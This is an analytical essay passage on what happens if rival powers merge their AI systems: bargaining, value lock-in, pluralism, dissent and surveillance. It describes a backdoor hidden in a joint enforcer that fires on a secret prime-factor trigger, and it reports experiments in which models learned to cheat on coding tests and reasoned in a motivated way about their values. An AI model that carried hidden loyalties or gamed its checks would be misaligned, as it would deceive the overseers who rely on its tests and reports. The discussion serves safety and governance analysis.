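Outsiders might not have to rely on goodwill if the negotiating powers feared becoming outsiders themselves. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society, their talents or their generation. Rival powers can approximate this, even though they know who they are, by negotiating before they know who will be ahead.

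Suppose A, B and C each think they are equally likely to be left out while the other two split the 100-unit prize equally. Each then has a two-thirds chance of 50 units and a one-third chance of nothing, for an average of 33.3. A guaranteed three-way split has the same average. But if each power's utility is the square root of its share, the guaranteed split has an expected utility of 5.8 and the gamble 4.7, so all three would agree in advance not to exclude anyone.

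This kind of uncertainty protects only those whose position a negotiator might end up in. A government can't become an animal or a person born in 2400, so the uncertainty gives it no reason to protect them. (Rawls's veil of ignorance does hide which generation people belong to, but he left animals outside his theory of justice.) The uncertainty also fades as one power pulls ahead.

Rawls wanted the powerful to ignore advantages they know they have. De Jasay (1996) objected that this demands far more than the ordinary idea of fairness, which is not free riding on other people's efforts. Developers could build negotiating systems that don't know which party they represent and ask them to draft the terms. But the parties themselves would know, and the stronger one could reject the draft.

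### Middle powers before the bargain

Middle powers, such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, have the best chance of gaining a place before the leaders settle, but they have little of the world's computing power. The United States has about 75% of AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). If computing capacity were the only kind of strength and a majority of it were enough to decide the outcome, every other state, including China, would have a Shapley value of zero.

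Abecassis and colleagues nevertheless think that a partnership of middle powers could build frontier models. They expect a leading training run in 2028 to cost $6.6 billion and the computing cluster behind it $20.6 billion, which they think several of these countries could afford together but none could sustain alone. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and the partnership could try to recruit them. States that don't develop frontier models would have to either depend on foreign systems, whose owners could cut them off, or fall behind.

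Others have similar plans. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that the EU start a group that shares the cost of frontier development and bets on alternative approaches such as AI for robotics. Taylor and Tan (2025), in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, model their plan on Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing. They point to Apertus, a Swiss open-source model for which AI laboratories and cloud providers pooled their computing resources. Companies are also joining forces across borders. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, describes the deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha as one of the efforts to offer alternatives to American and Chinese technology.

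Pooling probably won't get middle powers to the frontier. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that they will never catch up if AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly. Leicht concedes in *The Moonshot* that they have failed for years to get close, but argues that a country that wants real independence has to compete at the frontier anyway. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets the more modest goal of enough capacity and bargaining power to keep dependence from becoming subordination, and identifies industrial AI as the best opening. Instead of pooling, a country could also align itself fully with one superpower in return for guaranteed access, which Chatham House considers the most coherent strategy for many middle powers.

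Politicians have begun to take up the idea of pooling. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to work together in a speech at Davos in January 2026, and McElroy (2026), in *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI*, saw similar thinking behind Carney's visit to Europe that September. Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) reports that in October a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the EU to outline a "Middle Power Charter". Middle powers have little leverage for now. An anonymous adviser quoted in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen".

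The research group Forethought published a plan in which middle powers would support the United States against China in return for access to its best AI systems, and would not need to build frontier models themselves. If the United States refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. They might also demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States cut them off after developing superintelligence. While they still had this leverage, they would press for a superintelligence that refuses to help anyone conquer them.

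This plan depends on the rivalry that a merger would end. If the United States and China agreed to merge their systems, a middle power could no longer threaten to change sides, and it could only ask as a favour for anything it hadn't already secured.

But a merger would remove one obstacle to the second part of the plan. Forethought acknowledges that a truly binding refusal would require the United States to permanently hand military and political power to an AI, which Americans might consider insane. Two powers that build a joint enforcer have already accepted something close to that. They would then give up little by agreeing to a clause that forbids attacks on third countries, provided neither wanted to attack one. Middle powers should therefore ask for the clause while the two powers are still negotiating the enforcer's design and still need the middle powers' chips to build it.

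### One master or two

Outsiders can be safer under a merger than after a takeover, because only one of the merging parties needs to care about them. Suppose A cares slightly about the outsiders, B is indifferent to them, and A has a 60% chance of winning a war. A war would then give the outsiders a 60% chance of living under the power that cares. In a merger, A can insist on protecting them, and B has little reason to object if they need only a billionth of the resources. The merger makes their protection nearly certain and also spares them a war in which many of them might die.

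Forethought gives another reason to prefer several powers to one. When several actors bargain, they tend to justify their demands by appealing to norms that benefit everyone, so their agreements may reflect their better values. This is plausible for public negotiations, but less so for the private treaties in the two scenarios, which the AI systems conceal from most of the people affected.

The same arithmetic can work against outsiders. Suppose A is indifferent to them and B is hostile, perhaps because it wants to suppress a religion everywhere. A war would give B a 40% chance of taking charge. In a merger, B can ask for the suppression as one of its terms, and A will agree in return for a small concession. In the partitions of Poland, for example, Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to divide a weaker neighbour among themselves in three stages, and after the last, in 1795, no Polish state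 remained.

Indifference is probably more common than hostility, so outsiders who need little and whom nobody wants to harm should usually prefer a merger to a takeover. A minority that B's government persecutes has more reason to fear a merger. If A won outright, that government would fall, and A might have no interest in continuing the persecution. In a merger, B could demand control over its own population, and the enforcer would stop A from intervening.

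## Whether merged values would become permanent

A persecuted minority, or a party that bargained badly, might put up with a merged order if it expected the order to collapse within a century or two. History gives some reason to expect that, since empires fall and later generations abandon their founders' beliefs. Some writers on AI think this history is a poor guide to an order run by machines.

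### What counts as lock-in

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord described lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". The physicist Jess Riedel wrote in notes from 2021 that if an AI singleton, in Bostrom's sense, has stable values, those values are locked in. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in from a certain moment if an observer would have had notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards. In a global value lock-in, many different values might have guided powerful actors beforehand, but afterwards all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

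The definitions can give different answers for the same case. Suppose the successor in a fusion could rewrite its own goals in a second but will never want to. Whether change is "almost impossible" then depends on whether the successor's own choices count as options. Finnveden and colleagues would still call the goals locked in, because an observer could predict that they will stay the same. The philosopher William MacAskill sides with them in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He objects that a definition based on being unable to escape leaves out rulers who could change course but won't, and he thinks they are among the main cases "lock-in" should cover.

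The predictive definition also covers cases without a singleton. If two powers kept unchanging values on either side of a border that neither could cross, those values would be locked in too, so a partition does not rule out lock-in.

Under this definition, a lasting merger would lock in values as firmly as one side's victory in a war. Before a war that A has a 60% chance of winning, nobody knows whose values will prevail. The war would remove that uncertainty by selecting one side's values, while a merger would remove it by fixing a mixture, which preserves more of what the parties cared about. Even if the mixture's weights shifted by design, as in Critch's bargain, the outcome would only move between the same two sets of goals.

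But this kind of lock-in is not always bad. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to fix somebody's current best guess from the settled opinion of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to argument. A merger that two presidents sign in a week of panic and one that two populations debate for a century might both count as lock-in, because an observer could predict the future equally well in either case. An institution could also be stable against everything except a few sources of change that its founders endorse, such as votes or moral reflection.

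### Keeping a record for a million years

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will make such stability technically possible, even without superintelligence. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. To last, an institution would have to record its values in enough detail, copy them without errors, apply them to situations its founders never imagined, and stop anyone from overthrowing it.

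Writing records very little of what people value. The Bible has survived, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it about technologies they had never heard of. An AI system could question an institution's founders at length about borderline cases and keep enough information about them to predict their answers to new ones. If scientists learn to emulate human brains in software, the institution could store the founders' minds.

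A merger has two sets of founders who disagree, which makes the record harder to complete. When negotiators can't agree on what a clause should mean, they often leave it vague, so there is no agreed meaning that questioning could uncover.

Preventing copying errors is the easiest part of the argument. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its values, each with a 1% chance of damage in any year, and trusts whatever most of the copies contain. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is

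3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³

or about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%.

The institution also has to repair damaged copies. If nobody checked the three copies for a century, there would be a 70% chance that most of them were damaged by the end. Yearly repairs would reduce the chance of losing the majority during that century to about 3%. With fifteen copies repaired yearly, the risk would be below one in a million over a million years.

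A computer can protect a long calculation in the same way, by breaking it into parts, running each part on several machines and passing on the most common result. Each doubling of the calculation's length adds only a fixed number of machines.

All of this assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would have to spread its copies across the Earth and eventually across space. Distance doesn't help if every copy contains the same flaw. If B's engineers hid a loyalty to B in a joint enforcer and A's inspectors missed it, fifteen copies would preserve that loyalty as reliably as the treaty.

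### Old values in new cases

Error correction protects the record of a bargain but not its interpretation. Suppose a treaty forbids two parties, A and B, from stationing weapons in each other's half of space. Two hundred years later, A invents a broadcast that can persuade B's people of almost anything. Although the treaty's text is unchanged, the enforcer still has to decide whether the broadcast is a weapon.

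The enforcer might decide differently after two hundred years of experience than at the start. An AI system that acts in the world has to keep learning, and if its values are mixed up with everything else it knows, as they seem to be in humans, learning may change them.

To guard against this drift, Finnveden and colleagues propose starting a fresh copy of the original system. The copy would have learned nothing since the founding, and the institution would tell it only what it needs to judge the case. The briefing could sway the verdict, so the institution would start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them argue. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the Constitution means. For routine work, the institution could reset its systems often and have copies with less experience supervise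 those with more.

These methods should catch random drift. It is less clear what the institution should do if every fresh copy objects to what the experienced system has come to believe. A bishop from 1700 would probably object to modern views on religious freedom, but that wouldn't show that three centuries of argument had corrupted people's values. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the line between drift and a proper response to new information depends on the goal. An institution that feared drift enough could refuse to consider troublesome arguments, or stop all progress in philosophy and even technology. So the institutions that could last most easily would also be among the least likely to discover that their founders had made a mistake.

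When two suspicious parties build a system together, testing may not reveal sabotage, because the system could behave well in every test and badly only when it receives an input that no tester can produce. One such input is the pair of prime factors of a number hundreds of digits long, which is easy to check but infeasible to find by calculation. B's engineers could multiply two large primes and hide the product in the enforcer, so that only B would know the factors that trigger the bad behavior. The parties could put the system under supervision whenever such an unprecedented input appears. They could also inspect the system's internal workings, and Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually develop highly transparent AGI.

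They also acknowledge that nobody has yet solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They think a dominant institution would face an easier version of it. The institution could settle for human-level systems, accept values that were only close to the intended ones, and use slow and expensive methods, because it could forbid anyone to build a faster but less reliable rival. But parties to a merger would have to build the first version of their enforcer while still competing with each other, and any flaw they missed might then be hard to correct.

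Finnveden and colleagues expect that if alignment fails, AI systems with unintended goals would probably end up ruling the world, rather than ordinary human politics continuing with its frequent changes.

### An institution that most powers support

A dominant institution could build loyal AI systems that far outnumber people. It would then not have to rely on disloyal workers or soldiers, and it could watch anyone who might become a threat, though this would somewhat restrict their freedom. Finnveden and colleagues think it might only have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming an institution of similar strength, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

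Natural disasters would rarely be a serious danger to the institution. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten civilisation mainly because their dust blocks sunlight for a few years, and AI systems could run on nuclear power until it cleared. The remaining threats are alien civilisations, which might be stronger than the institution when they met, and the eventual exhaustion of usable energy.

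Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution much like the one a merger would create could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if states holding most of the world's wealth and military strength created it together and armed it well enough to defend itself. They consider coordination a larger obstacle than expense, but they suggest that nations with conflicting values might overcome the commitment problem by designing what amounts to a joint enforcer.

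They are confident that a society could store information and fend off outside threats, but less certain that AI systems would keep the intended values. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't exclude every source of drift. They are especially confident about stability for a million years on Earth, which a completely stagnant society could manage. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

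These are judgments about what people could build. Finnveden and colleagues leave open the possibility that almost nobody would want an institution that its own founders could never change.

### What used to bring regimes down

Foreign armies have ended many regimes that were meant to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after twelve years, and the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also change a regime without invading. Japan had almost given up guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier.

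Caplan thinks this example was so damaging because rulers die. He wrote on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian state needs loyal successors, but as long as freer states exist, it has to expose potential successors to them or fall dangerously behind. He concluded that the great dangers were any technology that solves the succession problem and any movement towards world government. A merger of rival AI systems would combine these two dangers.

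Death may do less to end dictatorships than Caplan supposed. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would hold power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons.

New technology has also changed what people value. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This kind of change would slow as inventors ran out of major things to invent. It might stop mattering long before then, because a new technology is unlikely to help a powerless group defeat an institution that controls almost everything.

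Rebellions usually succeed when soldiers or police join them or stand aside. An army of loyal machines would do neither.

Whether an order began with an agreement or a conquest makes little difference to most of these causes:

| Cause of past change | Takeover | Fusion | Joint enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign conquest | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| The example of other societies | Ends | Ends | Continues if the parties live differently and can see each other |
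| Death of rulers | Ends if an AI system or an unageing person rules | Ends | Ends for the enforcer, but not for human governments under it |
| New technology | Mostly ends | Mostly ends | Cannot easily upset the treaty, but can change life within each share |
| Rebellion | Ends if loyal machines run the army | Ends if loyal machines run the army | Ends for rebellions against the treaty, but not necessarily against a party's own rulers |

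The entries for takeover and fusion assume that the order covers the whole world and that its AI systems stay loyal. On those assumptions, a fusion is no easier to change than a conqueror's empire. A joint enforcer allows more change because it needs to keep only the bargain fixed. The parties' own values could continue to evolve, unless each party used the same technology to prevent change in its own society.

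A party might make its values permanent without terrorising anybody. MacAskill points out that after AGI most new minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose the systems' values. He recalls the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances when an older generation dies and a new one grows up with better ideas. Moral progress may work the same way, and it might stop if each generation could design the next one to agree with it.

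### Ten years at a time

A merged order could become permanent gradually, even if its founders initially wanted only to get through a dangerous decade. A government that could probably hold power for 10 years might learn in that time how to hold it for another 20, then for 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The idea depends on the risk falling with each extension. Suppose the chance of losing control is 10% in every period. An order then has a 35% chance of surviving ten such periods (just over 10,000 years) and no chance of lasting forever. But if the founders halve the risk each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the order has about an 81% chance of never failing.

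The risk may well fall over time, because an institution would learn how to build more stable AI and, once it had paid for inspections and central enforcement, might extend them cheaply. Finnveden and colleagues add that a group unsure of its values could first secure its position and then reflect for hundreds of years, growing more certain. Its values might then become locked in without anyone deciding on this at a single moment.

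A supposedly temporary merger is riskier than it looks. Two governments might agree to reconsider after twenty years, but by then the enforcer would control most of the chips, and each government might need the other's consent to change anything.

MacAskill applies the argument to treaties as well as to single governments. Two countries could make a treaty binding indefinitely if each could verify that all military and law-enforcement AI in both countries was aligned with the treaty. He thinks this would be possible in principle once people understand neural networks well enough to see what an AI system is trying to do.

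MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so two thirds of it would remain after 2100. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI systems. The estimate is a personal judgment, and he says he isn't confident that the events behind it will occur.

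### Decay and competition

Robin Hanson had already disputed much of this in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of an earlier book by MacAskill on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson argued that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software decays even though it doesn't die. AGI might be an exception if its values formed a separate module that learning didn't change, but Hanson sees good reasons to doubt that it will be.

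In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks whether a world government would decay as large programs do. Programmers adapt a program to new hardware and new demands, and their changes make more of its parts depend on one another. Each further change then takes more work, until it is easier to write a new program. Legal systems also become more tangled with age, although rulers occasionally simplify them, as Justinian did with Roman law. Hanson also points to older firms, which grow more slowly, and to empires, which rise and fall.

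Such an institution might decay, but Hanson's comparison with software only partly supports him. A program decays because its users keep asking for changes and the machines around it change. If it kept doing the same job on the same hardware, it would run as well as it did on the first day. A stagnant institution could avoid decay similarly. One that wanted to grow could rebuild its working systems from the stored original whenever they became too tangled, which no human government can do. Each rebuild could introduce mistakes, however, so Hanson's objection is stronger against an institution that grows and invents than against a stagnant one.

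A world government might also stay in power despite decaying. When a firm decays, its competitors take its customers, but a world government has no competitors. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that a world government could preserve itself more easily, even if it did harm, because it would face no outside threats. He went further in a later post there, *Beware Competent World Govt*, calling a competent world government with bad values the most worrying scenario. He is sceptical that AGI makes values permanent, but he shares the fear of a central power that outlasts its usefulness.

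In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could be the most important in history, and described his earlier treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He expects technology to weaken many causes of change, including ageing, natural disasters and rulers' inability to see what is going on. He thinks competition between societies is less likely to disappear, because governments with advanced technology could still attack one another or bargain under the threat of attack.

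Karnofsky expects competition to last longer than any other cause of change, but a successful merger would end it. He thought competition might end if, for example, the major powers negotiated a division of the galaxy and committed never to encroach on one another. He also listed a "negotiated setup" among the arrangements that might lock in a society's chosen properties.

Karnofsky argues that an open society has many opportunities to become closed, while a society bent on lock-in could make itself permanent within a few years. If an open society had a 1% chance of closing in each century, its chance of closing at some point in 10,000 years would be about 63%. This reasoning depends on closed societies never reopening. If they had a 10% chance of collapsing in each century, the world would be closed only about 9% of the time in the long run. Hanson's point about decay therefore matters a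 great deal, even if decay is slow.

Values might still narrow if rival AI systems stayed separate. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers a future in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. World government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent this in principle, and Assadi finds it hard to see how it could be prevented otherwise. Hanson agrees that competition may eventually make values converge, but he guesses that central control would do it much faster. If both are right, refusing to merge would only delay the narrowing.

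### Trained values under further training

Experiments on current language models can test whether values that developers train into a model survive when it continues learning, which is a small part of the argument.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares models whose training included the desired values from the start with models that acquired them later. The researchers then trained all the models further on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material unrelated to values. Every model's scores fell on two tests of values, although the models that had learned the values from the start stayed ahead. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules, fell much further. The success rate of one standard type of jailbreak rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model.

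The researchers also mixed 3,000 samples from the original safety training into the chemistry material, where they made up about 5% of the new training. The jailbreak success rate fell back to about 2%, and the scores on values mostly recovered. This resembles the plan of returning regularly to a stored original, and it worked with little added data.

Whether values last also depends on what later training teaches. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes a language model that developers had taught compassion for animals midway through its training. The model had 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Further training in being helpful to users significantly weakened that compassion, while further training in programming preserved it. The researchers suggest that values fade when new training competes with them for the same part of the network. They tested only one model and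 one set of texts about compassion.

In both experiments the damage was a side effect, whereas *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examines training that works directly against a model's values. The researchers gave the open model gpt-oss-20b a character based on written constitutions, first through documents and examples, then by having another model reward answers that followed the constitution. They next rewarded it for the opposite behaviour, such as cheating on programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. Some of the character survived, but it didn't stop the model from learning the bad behaviour, even when the researchers kept rewarding the model for following the constitution. After some of this training, the models with a trained character also used more motivated reasoning than the original gpt-oss-20b. If larger systems do the same, an enforcer might keep citing its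 treaty while acting against it, so asking the enforcer whether it was still loyal would be a poor test.

We can infer very little about superintelligence from these results. The models were small, and the experimenters chose the new training, whereas a system with some control over its own learning might protect its values or find cleverer reasons to reinterpret them. The results also aren't evidence against error correction, since a saved copy of the earlier model doesn't change when the model is retrained. They do show that today's methods don't make values stable by default in a system that keeps learning.

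Uneven drift might be worse for a merger than drift in general. If *Helpfulness Hurts* describes something common, further training could weaken one party's values and leave the other's intact, depending on which values the new skills interfered with. B could then lose part of its share without anyone cheating or even noticing, unless the parties kept testing for both sets of values.

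## Pluralism and dissent under a single authority

If a merged system slowly lost one party's values, somebody would have to notice and object. Whether anyone could depends on what kind of pluralism the merged order has. Pluralism can mean at least three things: people live in many different ways, several centres hold power, or the combined objective contains more than one set of values.

A society can have one kind of pluralism without the others. The Ottoman Empire let Christian and Jewish communities run their own courts for marriage and inheritance, but a single sultan could overrule any of them. Two rival kingdoms can divide power between them while imposing the same religion and way of life on their subjects.

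A merged order with only one centre of power can still have many ways of life and several values. It can also have several values without letting anybody choose among them. Suppose a successor values religious devotion and scientific discovery, each inherited from a different founder. It could let people decide whether to enter a monastery or a laboratory. It could also assign them, and a successor that valued only devotion and discovery would do so if assignment produced more of both.

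### The safeguards a singleton removes

Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic", meaning that it could contain many different ways of life. Its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its goals. He warned against assuming that it would be rigid, unimaginative and eager to expand its powers, as large bureaucracies often are. A superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms to increase the variety within it, if variety helped it achieve its goals.

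Bostrom saw a danger in having only one centre of power. A state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, and other states may invade it or intervene. Some of its people can emigrate, foreign inventions filter in, and flourishing societies abroad give reformers something to copy. These processes limit the damage one bad government can do, but none of them would limit a bad singleton. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies in different regions as a precaution. That should help if one of those societies makes a mistake, but much less if the singleton itself goes wrong, because it could then stop maintaining them.

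A joint enforcer would leave some of these safeguards in place. If A and B keep their own governments, B's people can still read about life under A, copy A's inventions and perhaps move there. But A can no longer intervene in B, and B no longer has to keep up with A.

The second change could be the more important one. Caplan argues on Econlib that pressure keeps totalitarian states open to freer ones. The change would remove that pressure, because the enforcer guards B's borders however poor and backward B becomes. B's rulers could then close the country, and the example of freer states would lose its effect there without any change to the treaty.

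It is uncertain how much foreign examples achieve by themselves. Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2010, blamed the Soviet collapse on half-hearted communists like Mikhail Gorbachev, who weren't evil enough to keep power. He thought Stalin would have murdered a few million people in Gorbachev's place and would still be ruling. A reader quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* wondered why the later leaders lost their nerve, and suggested "sideward glances at western prosperity". North Korea, whose rulers have kept power for decades next to a much richer South Korea, fits Caplan's account. A foreign example can do little against a ruler who has no doubts, and the designers of a merged system would try hard to build one that never doubts its objective.

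In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and the estimate predates today's AI. He also warned that turning to world government for protection against global catastrophes could lead to a worse one.

Immanuel Kant had a similar fear in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he preferred separate states to a universal monarchy because he thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. He expected such a monarchy to become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. Rawls followed him in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), predicting that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom.

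Kant and Rawls both expected size to weaken a government, but AI may change that. In a talk at a San Diego workshop in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asked why ancient Egypt never grew into a world empire. A pharaoh who wants more land has to send a general, who may try to take the throne, and then officials, who may keep the taxes. An AI system could send copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them, at least over short distances. If Millidge is right, a despotic world state run by AI would be much less likely to fall apart than Kant and Rawls thought.

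### How far dissent can go

Suppose a group comes to reject what the highest authority is doing. It can try to speak, organise, leave, withhold resources or change the authority's objective. These steps form a rough ladder, since each usually threatens the authority more than the one before. How far up a group can climb depends on the kind of order it lives under:

| What the group tries | Fusion | Joint enforcer | Conqueror's order |
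|---|---|---|---|
| Speak | Possible if the combined objective leaves room for criticism | Up to each party's government, unless the treaty protects speech | Possible if the conqueror tolerates it |
| Organise | Possible until the successor sees a threat | Up to each party's government, except for plans against the enforcer | Possible until the conqueror sees a threat |
| Leave | Only for another region under the same successor | Possible between the parties' territories, if both governments agree | Only for another province |
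| Withhold resources | Has little effect once machines do the work | Works against a government that still needs its people, but not against the enforcer | Works while the conqueror needs local labour |
| Change the objective | Only by a procedure that the founders built in | Can change a party's own goals, but not the treaty | Possible if the conqueror or an heir gives way |

A liberal conqueror might allow more dissent than a strict merged order, so we can infer little about life under an order from the fact that it began with an agreement. A human conqueror also depends on other people, which an AI system may not. In the 1930s the British governed more than 300 million Indians with a senior civil service of little more than a thousand. They relied on Indian clerks, soldiers and taxpayers, so Gandhi's campaigns of non-cooperation seriously threatened their rule. An AI successor that ran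 its own factories and police could ignore a general strike.

The successor might still respond to people it doesn't need. Its combined objective can refer to what people want now or to what the founders wanted when they signed. In the first case, a protest gives the successor information relevant to its objective, and it may respond even though nobody can force it to. In the second, even mass protests by the founders' grandchildren would give it no reason to change, because its objective doesn't include what they want.

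Dissent could also come from inside a fusion. Millidge expects that minds which combine into a larger "super-mind" will need a defence against "mind cancer", in which some of them begin to reproduce for their own benefit. But a mind that honestly concluded that the combined objective was wrong would also stop doing its assigned work. A defence that removes every mind that departs from the objective would remove this one too, and whatever it had noticed would be lost.

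### When nowhere lies outside

A worldwide order changes leaving more than any other step a dissenter can take. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation people depend on gets worse, they can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. The two can interfere with each other. Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, and Hirschman's explanation was that the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, had already switched to lorries.

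This suggests a hopeful view of a world without exit, in which the most determined critics have to stay and fight. Hirschman's later work on East Germany partly supports this view. For decades, the chance of getting to West Germany had drawn away people who might have led an opposition. But in 1989 exit and voice worked together. Thousands of East Germans left through Hungary that summer, and their departure helped prompt street protests by people who wanted to stay in the country.

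Hirschman's cases don't apply easily to a merged order. Nigeria's government could have lost political support over its railways, and East Germany was losing workers it needed. People who couldn't leave a merged order would have more reason to complain, but that wouldn't make an authority that neither needs nor fears them more likely to give way.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* makes two related objections: people harmed by a world government's policies couldn't "vote with their feet", and voters would be even more ignorant than in national democracies. One vote among billions almost never decides an election, so a voter has little reason to study the candidates. Someone choosing where to live has a much better reason to study the alternatives, because that choice will take effect.

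Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes one way a single authority might allow pluralism. He imagined a framework in which people form whatever communities they like. A community may be as strict as its members wish, provided they join freely and can leave. A minimal state above the communities stops them from attacking one another and protects each person's right to leave. Nobody can leave the framework itself, but this matters less if people can leave any community they dislike.

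A joint enforcer could serve as Nozick's minimal state, since it would already have to stop the parties from attacking each other. Protecting a right to leave would be an additional duty, and the parties have little reason to include it in a treaty meant to protect them from each other. A government that needs workers will want to keep them, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall. If machines do the work instead, the government may be willing to let people leave, but no other government will be eager to admit them. A right to leave would therefore have to include a place that must accept anyone who comes. If the parties are dividing up space, they could set aside a small part of it for new communities while giving up very little themselves.

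People also have to know that other ways of life exist. Nozick raised this problem for children, who don't choose the community they grow up in and may never hear about any other. If B's schools taught that A's territory was a wasteland, few people would use their right to move there. The enforcer could prevent this only by checking what B tells its people, and B might well find that more intrusive than arms inspections.

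Millidge mentions a looser arrangement like that of slime moulds, which live as single cells, combine into one body to reproduce, and then separate again. AI systems might likewise combine for one task and separate afterwards. Members of such a union could still leave, but the commitment problem would return.

### Watching for a rival system

However much freedom the communities have, the order has to stop them from building an AI system that could defeat the enforcer. It might begin by monitoring only large data centres, which are hard to hide. But suppose that a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, and that better methods halve this number every year. After ten years about 100 chips would be enough, and after seventeen a single chip. To prevent every such system, the enforcer would have to monitor more and more places, eventually including every home with a computer.

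The enforcer could avoid most of this in two ways. It could control the few factories that make advanced chips and allow only chips that block forbidden programs. Or it could keep growing until a system as powerful as today's best no longer threatened it. Neither solution is complete, because somebody may have kept old chips, and a small AI system that couldn't defeat the enforcer might still help its owner make a plague.

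Preventing that would take much more surveillance than protecting the enforcer. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered inventions that would let almost anyone cause mass destruction, and concluded that a general ability to cope with them would require real-time worldwide surveillance. His example was a "freedom tag", a device worn around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom also discusses the downsides of surveillance and global governance, as a commenter pointed out under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an EA Forum essay that criticises him. The commenter quoted him as saying that the case for both is only as strong as the probability that such inventions are possible.

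Most of the people under surveillance would be harmless. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* describes a case in which 999 of every 1,000 people doing risky research have good aims, and some will produce medical breakthroughs. Suppose there are a million such researchers, and a monitoring system catches 99% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 990 dangerous people and 9,990 harmless ones. To tell them apart, the authority has to find out more about all of them, perhaps by reading their letters and questioning their friends, so monitoring can expand even if nobody wants a police state.

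An AI monitor might stay within its limits better than a human police force. It could read everything in a laboratory, report only whether the laboratory had broken the rule, and erase the rest. A human inspector can't forget what he has seen and may be tempted to use it. But the cameras, and the power to act on what they record, would remain, so the limits would be only as safe as the procedure for changing them. Anyone who gained the right to change the monitor's instructions could have it search for critics instead of chips. This is the danger of a "turnkey" system, which a later ruler only has to switch on.

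Even a perfectly limited monitor would restrict some speech. If better methods reduce the number of chips needed to build a rival AI, publishing those methods helps people build one. The enforcer would have to allow such papers and watch more places, or ban them and decide which ideas people may discuss. Banning one kind of computer science may be justified, but it would require the enforcer to have censors.

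### Whether competition protects variety

Having several centres of power can threaten different ways of life as well as protect them. Europe had about five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900, according to the sociologist Charles Tilly in *The Formation of National States in Western Europe* (1975). The survivors had also become more alike in some ways, because a state struggled to survive without a standing army and the taxes to pay for it.

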